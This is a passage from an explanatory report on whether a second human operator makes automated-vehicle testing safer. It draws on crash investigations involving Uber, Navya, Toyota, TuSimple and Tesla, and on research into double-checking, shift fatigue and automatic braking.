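Colleagues sometimes tolerate each other's lapses, or join in, as the two Northwest pilots did with their laptops. Uber's records could have shown how often this happened in its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its video checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Cars generally carried two operators for roughly the first half of that period and one for the rest, but the published figures don't show how many of the 18 were alone. Comparing pairs with lone operators fairly would also require the hours driven under each arrangement. It would have to account for colleagues reporting offences that nobody would otherwise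 discover, which could make pairs look worse than they were.

Putting the phone away would not necessarily have made Vasquez attentive either. A critique on the website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by blaming her after describing how poorly people supervise automation. The investigators could reasonably hold both views, since streaming a show is a choice in a way that daydreaming isn't. But the criticism weakens the assumption that she would have behaved like the attentive driver in their calculation. One of the former operators told CityLab that he could go an hour or two without having to take over. Vasquez had already driven the route 73 times and could have reacted late even while facing the road.

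Herzberg's chance of survival with a second operator in the car depends heavily on whether that colleague would have kept Vasquez off her phone. If there was a 70 per cent chance of that, and a 70 per cent chance that Vasquez would then have avoided a fatal collision, Herzberg would have had a 49 per cent chance of survival even without a warning from the colleague. If a warning would have saved her in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total rises to about 59 per cent. It falls to about 37 per cent if the chance of deterrence is 30 per cent, and to 20 per cent if there is no deterrence. These inputs are guesses, but the lower chances of deterrence seem too pessimistic for something as conspicuous as watching television at the wheel.

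### Back to two operators

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat still recorded events, but now also had an explicit duty to monitor the road and the car along with the driver. Uber made many other changes at the same time.

| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One | Two |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
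| Route | 11.2-mile loop | One-mile loop |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off | On |
| Uber's software in an emergency | Delayed braking, and did not brake hard just to soften an impact | Brakes without the delay, even if only to soften an impact |
| Cabin camera | Recordings that managers rarely reviewed | Live alerts when the driver looks away, with reports to a supervisor |
| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |

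Any of these changes could have made testing safer, so a better safety record afterwards would not show what the second operator contributed. Uber also changed its software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have prevented the crash regardless of how many people were on board. The lower speed also makes a second operator's warning more useful. From 25 mph, the car can stop in about 23 feet instead of 70, so a warning that would have come too late in Tempe could be in time on the new route.

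A period without deaths would also reveal little, because fatal crashes are rare even when testing is done badly. Uber's fleet had driven two million miles by December 2017, according to company documents that CityLab cites from the New York Times, and had not yet killed anyone. Ten cars driving eight hours a day at 25 mph would need nearly three years to drive that far.

Comparing the periods before and after Uber removed the second operator doesn't settle the question either. The fleet had driven one million miles by September 2017, so it probably covered more than half of its total mileage after the change. Even if the number of operators had no effect on safety, a fatal crash would probably have fallen in the single-operator period.

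Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, had no better evidence when it set its rules. Its July 2018 guidance called for a second person in test cars on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, or enhanced training for a driver working alone. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance, but one cannot tell from the crash whether training is an adequate substitute for a second person.

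One possible effect of a second operator is that drivers look away less often. Uber couldn't measure this with its new cameras because every car now carried two people, leaving no lone drivers for comparison.

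## How have backup operators performed in other automated vehicles?

In Tempe, the only person on board had stopped watching the road. In three other crashes, someone on board noticed a problem and tried to intervene, but lacked a useful control, decided too late or had almost no time.

| Vehicle | Staff on board | Controls within reach | Attempt to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navya shuttle, Las Vegas, 2017 | An attendant | Emergency stop buttons | Pressed a stop button, then tried to alert the other driver |
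| Toyota e-Palette bus, Tokyo, 2021 | An operator, and an attendant for the passengers | Operator: buttons to start, slow down and stop | Operator pressed the slow-down button |
| TuSimple truck, Arizona, 2022 | A driver and a test engineer | Driver: steering wheel | Driver steered against the truck's turn |

### Las Vegas: a controller out of reach

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle was carrying seven passengers and an attendant around central Las Vegas, on its first day open to the public. It had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant could drive it with a hand-held controller, but according to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

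The shuttle detected a delivery truck reversing into an alley ahead and slowed down. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle stopped about three metres from the truck. The truck kept coming. The attendant and the passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, causing minor damage and no injuries.

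The passengers had also seen the truck, so a second person keeping watch would not have noticed anything new. If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn or perhaps moved the shuttle away. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual control wasn't meant for emergencies. That was also the policy of the company running the shuttle.

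The NTSB mainly blamed the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop further back, but it listed the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing factor. The company then told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip. In a letter to the federal regulator, the NTSB (2021) pointed out that the company had already assured the regulator, when applying to import the shuttle, that attendants would be placed where they could take over. A regulator who reads that a vehicle has a trained backup operator still doesn't know whether the operator can reach the controls.

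### Tokyo: a slow decision at a crossing

The e-Palette was a small electric bus that Toyota ran in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics, at no more than 19 km/h. On 26 August 2021, one collided with a visually impaired judo competitor on a crossing and slightly injured him. Japan's official committee on automated-vehicle accidents reconstructed the collision in its report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023).

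A Toyota employee was operating the bus while a colleague looked after the five passengers. The operator had to watch the surroundings constantly. He could start, slow or stop the bus, but he couldn't steer or accelerate.

As the bus approached the crossing, it detected somebody nearby and slowed almost to a halt. The operator pressed the button to continue. From then on, the software ignored people on the pavement beside the crossing, so that a traffic guide standing there could not hold up the bus indefinitely. Avoiding a collision depended on the operator until a pedestrian came very close to the bus.

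| Time relative to the bus stopping | Event |
|---:|---|
| 9.1 s before | The operator presses the button to continue |
| About 5 s before | The operator looks towards the pedestrian |
| About 4 s before | The bus enters the crossing, and the pedestrian turns towards it |
| 2.2 s before | The operator presses the slow-down button |
| 1.3 s before | The software begins normal braking, with the pedestrian within 50 cm |
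| 1.0 s before | The software begins emergency braking, with the pedestrian within 30 cm |
| 0.9 s after | The operator presses the emergency stop |

The committee thought the operator could have predicted the pedestrian's move about four seconds before the bus stopped. He reacted about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late, even allowing for a normal reaction time. He also chose the gentler of his two controls, a slow-down button that applied the brakes gradually to avoid throwing passengers off balance. The bus kept gaining a little speed for 0.6 seconds after he pressed it.

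The emergency stop braked harder, but after it was used, the control room would tell every other bus to pull in at a nearby stop, and specialists would have to recover the stopped bus. The committee couldn't interview the operator, so it is unclear whether this made him hesitate to use it. Toyota (2021) said a few days after the collision that he had also applied the emergency brakes, but the bus's data show that he did so only after it had stopped.

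A traffic guide at the crossing was also watching from outside the bus. According to the guide's employer, a security firm, the guide saw the pedestrian but didn't call out, having already signalled people to stop and not expecting him to walk on. The operator may have expected the guide to hold the pedestrian back. If so, he was relying on the guide, who was relying on a signal that the pedestrian probably couldn't see. The security firm also taught its guides that buses had priority, while Toyota taught its operators that pedestrians did.

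Training alone did not prevent the delay. Toyota's operators had about 130 hours of driving and classroom instruction before they practised in the village, including simulated emergencies. Police nevertheless attributed the collision to the operator's negligence and found nothing wrong with the vehicle, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). The committee also blamed vague plans for managing traffic at the crossing.

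When the service resumed five days later, each bus carried two safety staff instead of one, according to the BBC's *Tokyo 2020*. Operators now controlled the speed, and the number of guides at crossings rose from six to more than 20. The service ended on 4 September, far too soon to show whether the extra person on board helped.

### Arizona: two people and an old command

On 6 April 2022, a truck fitted with TuSimple's self-driving system suddenly turned left at about 65 mph on a motorway in Tucson, crossed the road and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. TuSimple told the US road safety regulator, in a report quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, that the driver and the test engineer had tried to engage the system when it was not working. According to an internal company account described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022),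 somebody in the cab had not restarted the system properly, and it then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old.

FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the driver tried to steer the other way. The Wall Street Journal reported that other TuSimple drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off, but it is unclear whether that happened in this crash. A truck at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, so the engineer had no time to give a useful warning. The driver would hardly have needed one, because drivers can feel the wheel turning.

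The engineer could have helped more before the truck turned. Two people took part in engaging a system that wasn't ready, and either could have checked its state first, as airline pilots check the autopilot's mode on their displays. But if the truck's screens looked normal, checking them wouldn't have revealed the problem to either person.

After the crash, TuSimple changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless it was fully working. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards like this would have prevented the crash, and that the truck should have rejected any command even a few hundredths of a second old. Such safeguards protect a lone driver as well as a pair. TuSimple first blamed human error but later accepted that its computer system was partly responsible. The federal truck safety agency closed its investigation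 without a penalty.

### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, state rules required a human driver instead, as Jacobs explains in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. A monitor in the passenger seat can't reach the pedals and must stretch to reach the steering wheel, so they would need a button or an on-screen control to stop the car quickly.

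On some trips without passengers, the monitor sat behind the wheel. Two of those trips ended in crashes while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget. One was the July 2025 collision with a fence in Austin. The other was in January 2026, when the remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

In both cars, a monitor had a wheel and pedals and could have braked, but it is unclear whether either tried. Once the remote operator took over, the monitor was supervising a colleague's driving instead of the software's, and probably had little idea what that colleague would do next. The monitor may also have assumed that the colleague was paying attention, having just taken control.

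By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla had asked the regulator for months to withhold parts of these reports, so the role of the remote operators became public late.

Tesla has since started a driverless service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in its first two months. As of November 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers in some Cybercabs without a driver and still using test drivers in others. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, noted in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the latest crash reports included five interventions by remote operators.

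### Answering a request or watching all the time

A remote worker who waits for a request, as the Tesla operator did before the fence collision, can't catch a silent failure, but one who watches the road continuously could in principle notice one before anyone in the car does.

Someone could have watched the Las Vegas shuttle continuously from its manufacturer's control centre in Lyon, France, which was open around the clock and could view the shuttle's cameras live. The attendant could also reach the centre by intercom. The manufacturer could have driven the shuttle from Lyon, but didn't because the network delay made it unsafe. Someone in Lyon who saw the truck would therefore have had even less power to prevent the collision than the attendant.

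Continuous watching also becomes less continuous as the number of cars grows. Suppose a remote worker checks ten cars in turn and looks at each for six seconds, so that a minute passes between the start of one look and the next. If a danger develops over five seconds, the chance that any part of it falls within a look at the right car is

(6 + 5) / 60 ≈ 18%

In some of those cases, the worker would see only the last moment. They would still have to understand the scene and act over a connection that adds delay. A remote worker supervising this many cars is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a car stuck at a closed road.

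### Backup drivers who stop watching

Some backup drivers have contributed to accidents by not paying attention. *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a guide for trial organisers from Japan's transport ministry, describes property damage after drivers made mistakes switching between automatic and manual driving. In one example the driver had looked away, and in another the driver had trusted the system too much. The ministry adapted its examples from real events, so they show that such lapses happen but not how often.

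The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also lists complacency among safety drivers as a finding. In its 2021 letter, the NTSB contrasted the distracted drivers in Tempe and in four crashes of partially automated cars with the attendant in Las Vegas, who was paying attention but couldn't take over. A camera that detects when a driver looks away might have helped the distracted drivers, but it wouldn't have helped the attendant.

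### Why crash counts don't show what monitors add

Tesla's robotaxis had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With nine crashes, the true rate could plausibly be between one crash per 29,000 miles and one per 120,000. Different reporting rules may explain more of the gap, because Tesla's reports include minor contacts that private drivers might not report to the police. But even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not show how often the same cars would have crashed without monitors.

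Crash counts leave out the crashes that monitors prevent. They are also hard to compare because companies tend to put monitors in the vehicles that need them most. Suppose cars running a company's new software would crash 20 times in a million miles without monitors, and monitors prevent 15 of those crashes. Cars running its older, better software crash four times over the same distance without monitors. The cars with monitors then have five crashes and the cars without them have four, even though the monitors prevented three quarters of the crashes in their cars.

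The Cybercab's first crashes show how easily comparing crashes with and without a driver could mislead. Four happened during driverless robotaxi service at no more than about 8 km/h, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. The difference in speed, rather than the driver's presence, could easily explain the injuries.

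Counts without mileage are harder still to interpret. Japan's transport ministry counted one accident or incident involving automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the rise to the growing scale of the trials and warns that it counted only the cases it knew about. Automated trucks accounted for three of the 145 automated-vehicle crashes that US regulators had listed by June 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal. This count is weak evidence about the safety of trucks or their two-person crews, because far fewer trucks than cars may have been on the road.

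### What intervention logs could show

Companies could learn more from records of when a monitor intervened. By Toyota's count, its e-Palette operators pressed the emergency stop 42 times during the Olympic period, or slightly more than once a day, and three times in the first 12 days of the Paralympic period, including once in the collision.

The drop might mean that the software had improved, that fewer people were around, or that operators had learned which situations the software could handle. Operators might also have become less willing to press the button. The number of stops isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to determine how many of the 45 prevented a collision.

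To find out what would have happened without an intervention, engineers would have to simulate the next few seconds from the recorded position and speed of everything nearby. The committee tried a related simulation to find out whether the emergency stop, or an earlier press of either button, would have prevented the collision in Tokyo. It could not get a reliable answer, partly because Toyota did not provide figures for how quickly the brakes would respond to each button. Much of the sensor data was also lost because, when the operator pressed the emergency stop, it cut all power to the bus before the computer had saved its latest records.

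With two people on board, a log would also have to show who reacted first. Suppose simulations confirm that 100 of a crew's interventions were necessary, and in ten of them the second person spoke before the driver acted. The second person then prevented at most ten crashes, because the driver might still have reacted in time. A cabin microphone and accurate times for every control input would be enough to count these cases. The log should also include false alarms, such as a shout that makes the driver brake hard in front of another car.

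Even a complete log would not show whether drivers watch more or less carefully when a second person is in the vehicle. To find out, a company would need to run the same software on the same routes with one-person and two-person crews, assigned at random. It could then compare how many dangerous errors each type of crew failed to correct in time. Such errors are much more common than crashes, so comparing them would take far fewer miles. Little of this information is public.

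### What testing rules require

Rules for testing automated vehicles mostly address whether anyone must be on board, and rarely whether one person is enough. According to the NTSB, the United States has no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing these vehicles on public roads, and many states have none either.

Nevada used to require at least one human operator in any automated vehicle being tested. A law signed in June 2017 allowed fully automated vehicles to run without one if they could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, when their automation failed. This condition works for failures that the vehicle detects, but it offers less protection against mistakes the software doesn't detect. The Las Vegas shuttle still carried an attendant five months later because its manufacturer, its sponsor and the city all required one.

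Pennsylvania's guidance after the Tempe crash went further, calling for either a second person or enhanced training on faster roads. The NTSB has not recommended a particular crew size. It wants states to make developers explain how they will manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. A developer could respond with a second operator, a camera that monitors the driver, or both. This flexibility makes sense because there is little evidence for any fixed crew size, but it depends on reviewers being able to tell whether a safeguard would work in practice.

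Authorities in Tokyo also chose technical measures and training after an automated bus swerved into a tree in August 2025 with three crew members on board. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) calls for a separate collision-avoidance system, limits on sudden steering and more practice for the supervising driver in handling such faults, but not for a larger crew.

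Companies have set their own standards for when to remove the last person from the cab. In 2022, the head of the trucking company Kodiak Robotics told The Wall Street Journal that he would keep safety drivers until he could confirm that his trucks were safer than an attentive human driver. TuSimple had already sent a truck 80 miles with nobody in the cab in December 2021, after completing fewer than half of the 500 practice runs it had planned. The TuSimple crash with two people on board happened four months after that trip.

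## What makes a second monitor more likely to work?

The automated bus that swerved into a tree in Tokyo had three crew members on board, so crew size is a poor guide to protection. Protection depends more on whether the second person checks independently, expects someone to review their work, knows what to watch, can act on what they see and is fully awake. Meeting each of these conditions has drawbacks, and in some vehicles a device would do the job better.

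### Checking without being told the answer

A person who knows what a colleague has concluded may look only for signs that the colleague is right. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Independent checking was more accurate than checking together.

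The size of the experiment gives a rough idea of how large the independent pairs' advantage was. If each pair used only one method, there were about 50 pairs per method, and a difference had to be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. At 0.4, a randomly chosen independent pair would beat a randomly chosen collaborative pair about 61 times in 100. If each pair used both methods, a smaller difference could have been significant. Because everybody worked in pairs, the experiment does not show whether either kind of pair does better than one person.

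Participants were also more accurate at matching pieces of information than at analysing and combining them. Checking that the autopilot shows the altitude a controller has just assigned is a matching task. Realising that a car should already be slowing down for a pedestrian is closer to analysis, so a second person may be less reliable at it.

In hospitals, two nurses often check a drug before one of them gives it, a practice called double-checking. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

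An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The difference is about one error per 1,160 medications, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

Hospitals may see little benefit from double-checks because the checks are rarely independent, even though hospitals ask for them to be. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a study published in 2021 in which Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses in a children's hospital. The nurses did the required double-checks more than 90 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent were independent. In most of the others, one nurse told the other what to expect, for instance by asking "Can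 you check this is morphine 5mg?"

The required checks had no significant effect on errors. When nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, errors were somewhat less common. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when one of them has a doubt, but they may also choose to double-check when they have more time, which would reduce errors anyway. The observations included too few independent checks to show whether independent checking works in hospitals.

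Independence can also increase false alarms. Cymek describes a study of mammograms in which hiding the first radiologist's result from the second slightly improved detection but also slightly increased false alarms. In her own experiment, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks raised fewer false alarms than first inspectors did. Independence is therefore most useful where a false alarm does little harm. A pilot who wrongly questions a setting wastes a few seconds, but a monitor who wrongly stops a car on a motorway could cause a crash.

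Some workplaces can separate two checkers almost completely. In the nuclear industry, "independent verification" means that one person sets a valve and another confirms its position later. Watson and Sides quote a definition that describes the check as "separated by time and distance" from the first action. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* similarly says that checklists for catching errors work best when the person who did the work isn't involved.

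Pilots can't separate themselves like this. They read displays that may use the same data, hear the same controller and have spent the last few hours talking to each other. They also need to talk, because a pilot can't judge whether a colleague has selected the right mode without knowing what the colleague is trying to do. If a pilot kept quiet about a plan to keep the check independent, the other pilot would be less likely to notice that the plan was wrong.

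Two pilots can still each form a view before hearing the other's. Asking "What height did the controller give us?" is a better check than asking "He said 8,000, didn't he?" Each pilot can also compare readings from separate sensors, which would have exposed the disagreement between the two altimeters on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, although one pilot can make that comparison alone. Even partial independence helps. In the earlier worked example of a pair that slackens, reducing dependence from high to moderate roughly halves the failures both people miss.

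### Recording what each person did

In the Berlin research, pairs did better than one person working alone when each member expected individual feedback. Recording and reviewing each person's work should help for the same reason, but only if the record shows how well each person checked, and two signatures on a form show little more than that two people were there.

A double-check can fail because nobody checks the incorrect step, or because somebody checks it and doesn't recognise the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found both. In 29 cases, a nurse or doctor made an error before the double-check, and all 29 errors reached the simulated patient, even though the nurses' check had covered the incorrect step in 14 of them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a drug-safety simulation, participants did a median of only one of the seven parts of a double-check.

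Human Reliability recommends checks that leave evidence of what the checker saw, such as writing down a pressure instead of initialling a box. Its article describes what some nurses called the "goldfish check", in which a colleague held up a bag of saline so far away that the checker could confirm only that it contained no goldfish. Nobody could tell this check from a careful one by the signature alone.

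*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons included interruptions, time pressure and having no colleague available. Four of the studies tested remedies. Ongoing feedback and barcode systems that allow auditing appeared to help, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. They measured whether nurses followed the procedure, and nurses who follow it more often don't necessarily catch more mistakes.

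Supervisors of a car or an autopilot produce even less to review, because much of their work is watching. A company can record where they look and how quickly they respond, but it can hardly score them on how they handle real failures. If the automation fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, a supervisor who makes 1,000 trips a year would face one failure a decade on average, which is far too few to tell a good supervisor from a poor one.

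Cymek notes that airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons into some images, which makes threats less rare and so helps screeners detect real ones. The same method could measure how often each supervisor misses failures. Suppose a company plants 50 harmless failures a year for each supervisor and reviews anyone who misses ten or more. A supervisor who normally misses 10 per cent would have about a 2 per cent chance of being reviewed each year, compared with about 96 per cent for one who normally misses 30 per cent.

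A company could test supervisors by showing a false reading on a screen that doesn't control the car, and use a simulator for failures too dangerous to stage on the road, such as a swerve in traffic. Even harmless tests distract people, and a supervisor who has seen many of them may mistake a real failure for another test.

Recording also raises a problem of trust, because people who expect punishment may behave well only when they know someone is watching and may stop reporting their own mistakes. If a company punishes misses but never counts false alarms, its supervisors have a reason to intervene whenever they are unsure. Someone also has to review the records, which Uber's managers rarely did before the Tempe crash.

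### A law that requires two checkers

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement. One of the European Commission's examples is software that compares a face from CCTV with a database of pictures.

Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the most consequential uses.

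The rule is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to 2 December 2027 from 2 August 2026, the original date given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

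The law requires two people to verify a match "separately", but under its explanatory text, little proof of this is needed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries could be a sufficient record. These entries may show only that two people clicked a button. Cymek's experiments suggest that the second person may look less carefully if they can see the first person's decision. Both people also check the same software-proposed match, so a convincing lookalike could mislead them both.

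Regulators will find it hard to judge whether such checks work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise that they tend to trust the machine too much. Planting some wrong matches would at least show how many get past both people.

The rule would work badly for driving anyway, because the car keeps moving while two people decide what to do. An organisation can usually wait for two people to compare photographs before it acts.

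### Watching the same thing or dividing it

Two supervisors can both watch everything, or each can take part of the job. Dividing the job gives each person less to watch and makes it clear who is responsible for what. It also removes some redundancy, because neither person is looking for what the other misses.

Suppose a person watching the whole scene misses 20 per cent of failures, while a person watching only half of it misses 8 per cent of the failures in that half. If failures are equally common in both halves, the options compare as follows.

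| Situation | Both watch everything | Each watches half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Their misses are unrelated | 4% missed | 8% missed |
| High dependence between them | 12% missed | 8% missed |
| One of them falls asleep | 20% missed | 54% missed |

Dividing the scene between two people works better than having both watch all of it if the second person would otherwise miss more than 40 per cent of what the first one misses. Dividing it works much worse if one of them stops watching, unless the other notices and takes over the whole scene.

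It seems sensible to divide some monitoring tasks and share others. In a test car, the driver could watch the road ahead while the second operator watches the pavements and compares the street with the objects the software displays. A pedestrian missing from the display could be an early sign of an otherwise silent failure. At crossings and junctions, both would look outside. Airline pilots do something similar. One flies and the other handles the radio, but both check each new autopilot mode.

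Companies should be selective about where they require two people to watch the same thing, because unnecessary checks can weaken necessary ones. Watson and Sides found that two-person checks at a nuclear site had become a superficial routine, and that this led operators to take other safety-critical checks less seriously, including the independent ones. Staff also disagreed about what the different kinds of check meant, and two people can't reliably cover for each other if they understand the job differently.

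Adding more of the same check rarely solves this problem. Human Reliability describes a site that added checkers after each mistake until seven people were checking the same thing together. The author admits the story may be exaggerated, but it shows why a company should find out how the second check failed before adding a third.

Extra duties can also keep a monitor from watching, even when roles are well divided. The safety pilot on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was passing messages to the cabin crew when he was most needed to watch the speed. A useful rule would let the monitor drop every other task during the riskiest parts of a trip, though those tasks would then have to wait or be done by someone else.

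### Agreeing in advance when to act

A monitor who notices something odd has to decide whether it is serious, what to say and how hard to press. With a scripted callout and an agreed limit, the monitor knows beforehand what to say and when to say it. This especially helps junior monitors, who can announce that the speed is ten knots too low because a rule requires it, without implying a judgement about the captain.

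A second monitor's warning should identify the problem or the action needed. On Asiana 214, the instructor could explain away a warning about the rate of descent. "Engines at idle" would have been harder to dismiss, and "go around", the standard call to abandon a landing, would have made the needed action clear to the pilot flying.

The colleague's reply also matters. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* describes a method for teams in which one person reads out each task and the colleague names it once it is complete, so the first person knows the colleague heard correctly. The FAA prefers a reply that states the actual setting, which takes a little longer.

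Limits work only if people follow them. On Berman's flights, most crews with unstable approaches broke the rules by continuing, and landed safely. Each safe landing gives the crew a reason to take the limit less seriously. An airline can counter this by reviewing flight data and asking crews about the approaches they should have abandoned, or by changing a limit that proves too strict.

In a car, the right limit for stepping in depends on whether the second operator has a brake pedal. A test car travelling at 25 mph towards a pedestrian must begin braking about 70 feet away to stop gently, at 0.3 g, so the second operator might agree to act if it hasn't slowed by then. Suppose the second operator takes half a second to say a one-word warning, and the driver takes 0.9 seconds to look up and understand and 0.6 seconds to brake, the mid-range times used for the Tempe crash. The car would travel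 73 feet before the driver braked, reaching the pedestrian. If the second operator has a pedal and presses it within 0.6 seconds, the car can stop about 25 feet short of the pedestrian.

Without the pedal, the operator would have to call out sooner. A limit based on an even gentler stop, at 0.15 g, would come at about 139 feet and leave just over three seconds for the warning and the response. But many cars that were going to brake normally wouldn't have started by then, so the operator would give more false warnings. Having a brake therefore gives the second person more time to see whether the car reacts.

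A second set of controls brings its own risks. Two people may act at the same time, or each may believe that the other has control. Handing over control can also use up valuable seconds, as it probably did on Turkish Airlines 1951. Crews need a short phrase for taking control, and practice in using it. In a car, it may be safer to give the second person only a brake, since two people can safely brake at the same time but can't usefully steer in different directions.

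The control must also be easy to use. People hesitate to use an emergency stop that disrupts the whole service, like the one on the Toyota bus in Tokyo. If a company wants monitors to stop the vehicle whenever they are in doubt, it should make sure an unnecessary stop causes little disruption and avoid criticising people for it.

### Keeping both people from tiring together

Two people who start work at the same time after equally short nights are likely to tire together, as the Batik Air pilots did. Staggering their shifts can help. For example, if long hours make each person drowsy for the last two hours of a ten-hour shift, two people who start together will both be drowsy for those two hours. If one starts five hours after the other, someone else is alert when either of them gets drowsy.

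Staggered shifts help less with sleepiness caused by the body clock. Most people are sleepiest in the early morning, whenever they started work, so two supervisors in the same vehicle at 4 a.m. may both struggle to stay awake. A remote supervisor in another time zone might not. The manufacturer of the Las Vegas shuttle had its control centre in Lyon, where it is early afternoon when it is 4 a.m. in Las Vegas. An alert person there couldn't have driven the shuttle safely but could have checked that the attendant was awake.

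Taking turns is another remedy. Mackworth's watchers kept up their performance better with half-hour breaks, and two people could swap the main watching duty every half hour. But if the person on break stops watching completely, the vehicle has only one monitor. A company that wants regular breaks and two alert people at all times needs a third person, or trips short enough that the breaks can fall between them.

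Before a trip, somebody should also ask how both people slept. The Batik Air pilots passed a medical check that didn't measure how little they had slept, and they flew even though the first officer had said he was tired. Asking helps only if the company has a replacement available and doesn't penalise people for honest answers.

If a company staffs pairs by lengthening everyone's shifts, two tired people may do no better than one rested person, particularly if they are tired at the same hours.

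### Using a device instead

A technical safeguard is appealing partly because it fails for different reasons than a person does. Boredom and deference to a captain don't affect it, and whatever else makes a person miss a danger won't necessarily make the device miss it too.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention camera | A driver who looks away or closes their eyes | The driver faces the road but is thinking of something else, or sunglasses hide the eyes |
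| Automatic emergency braking | An obstacle ahead, even if nobody is watching | The sensors miss the obstacle, the car brakes for nothing, or somebody has switched the system off |
| Cockpit alert | A condition its designers foresaw | It comes too late, a sensor is wrong, or the crew miss or misread it |
| Automatic train control | A train about to pass a stop signal | The railway hasn't fitted it, or it isn't working |
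| Second person | Problems nobody foresaw, and a colleague who can no longer do the job | The person is tired, relies on the colleague, keeps quiet or speaks too late |

An attention camera monitors the supervisor, not the road. It might have helped in Tempe but not in Las Vegas, where the attendant was already watching. It may also miss people who look without taking anything in, as the students seem to have done when they checked circuit boards that a robot had already inspected.

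Automatic emergency braking does not depend on a supervisor. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, its system usually avoided the pedestrian without anyone having to see her or shout a warning. The car had this system on board, but it was off that night, so it gave no protection.

New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, examined a train that passed two stop signals after people misread signals and missed calls. In *Train passes two stop signals exposes nationwide rail safety issue*, TAIC judges it "virtually certain" that the European Train Control System, which can brake a train automatically, would have stopped the train before the second signal. This judgement covers only one incident, but the rate at which trains passed stop signals on the country's network rose from 1.2 per million kilometres in 2020 to 3.2 in 2025.

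An automatic brake can work as well as a second person. Suppose a lone driver misses 10 per cent of dangerous failures, and the brake independently fails to prevent 30 per cent of the crashes that would follow. Then 3 per cent of dangerous failures end in a crash. If the driver relies on the brake and misses 20 per cent, the figure rises to 6 per cent, about the same as for the slackening pair at moderate dependence. The brake costs far less per mile than a second salary. But it must use different sensors or software from the automation it backs up, or it may miss the same pedestrian.

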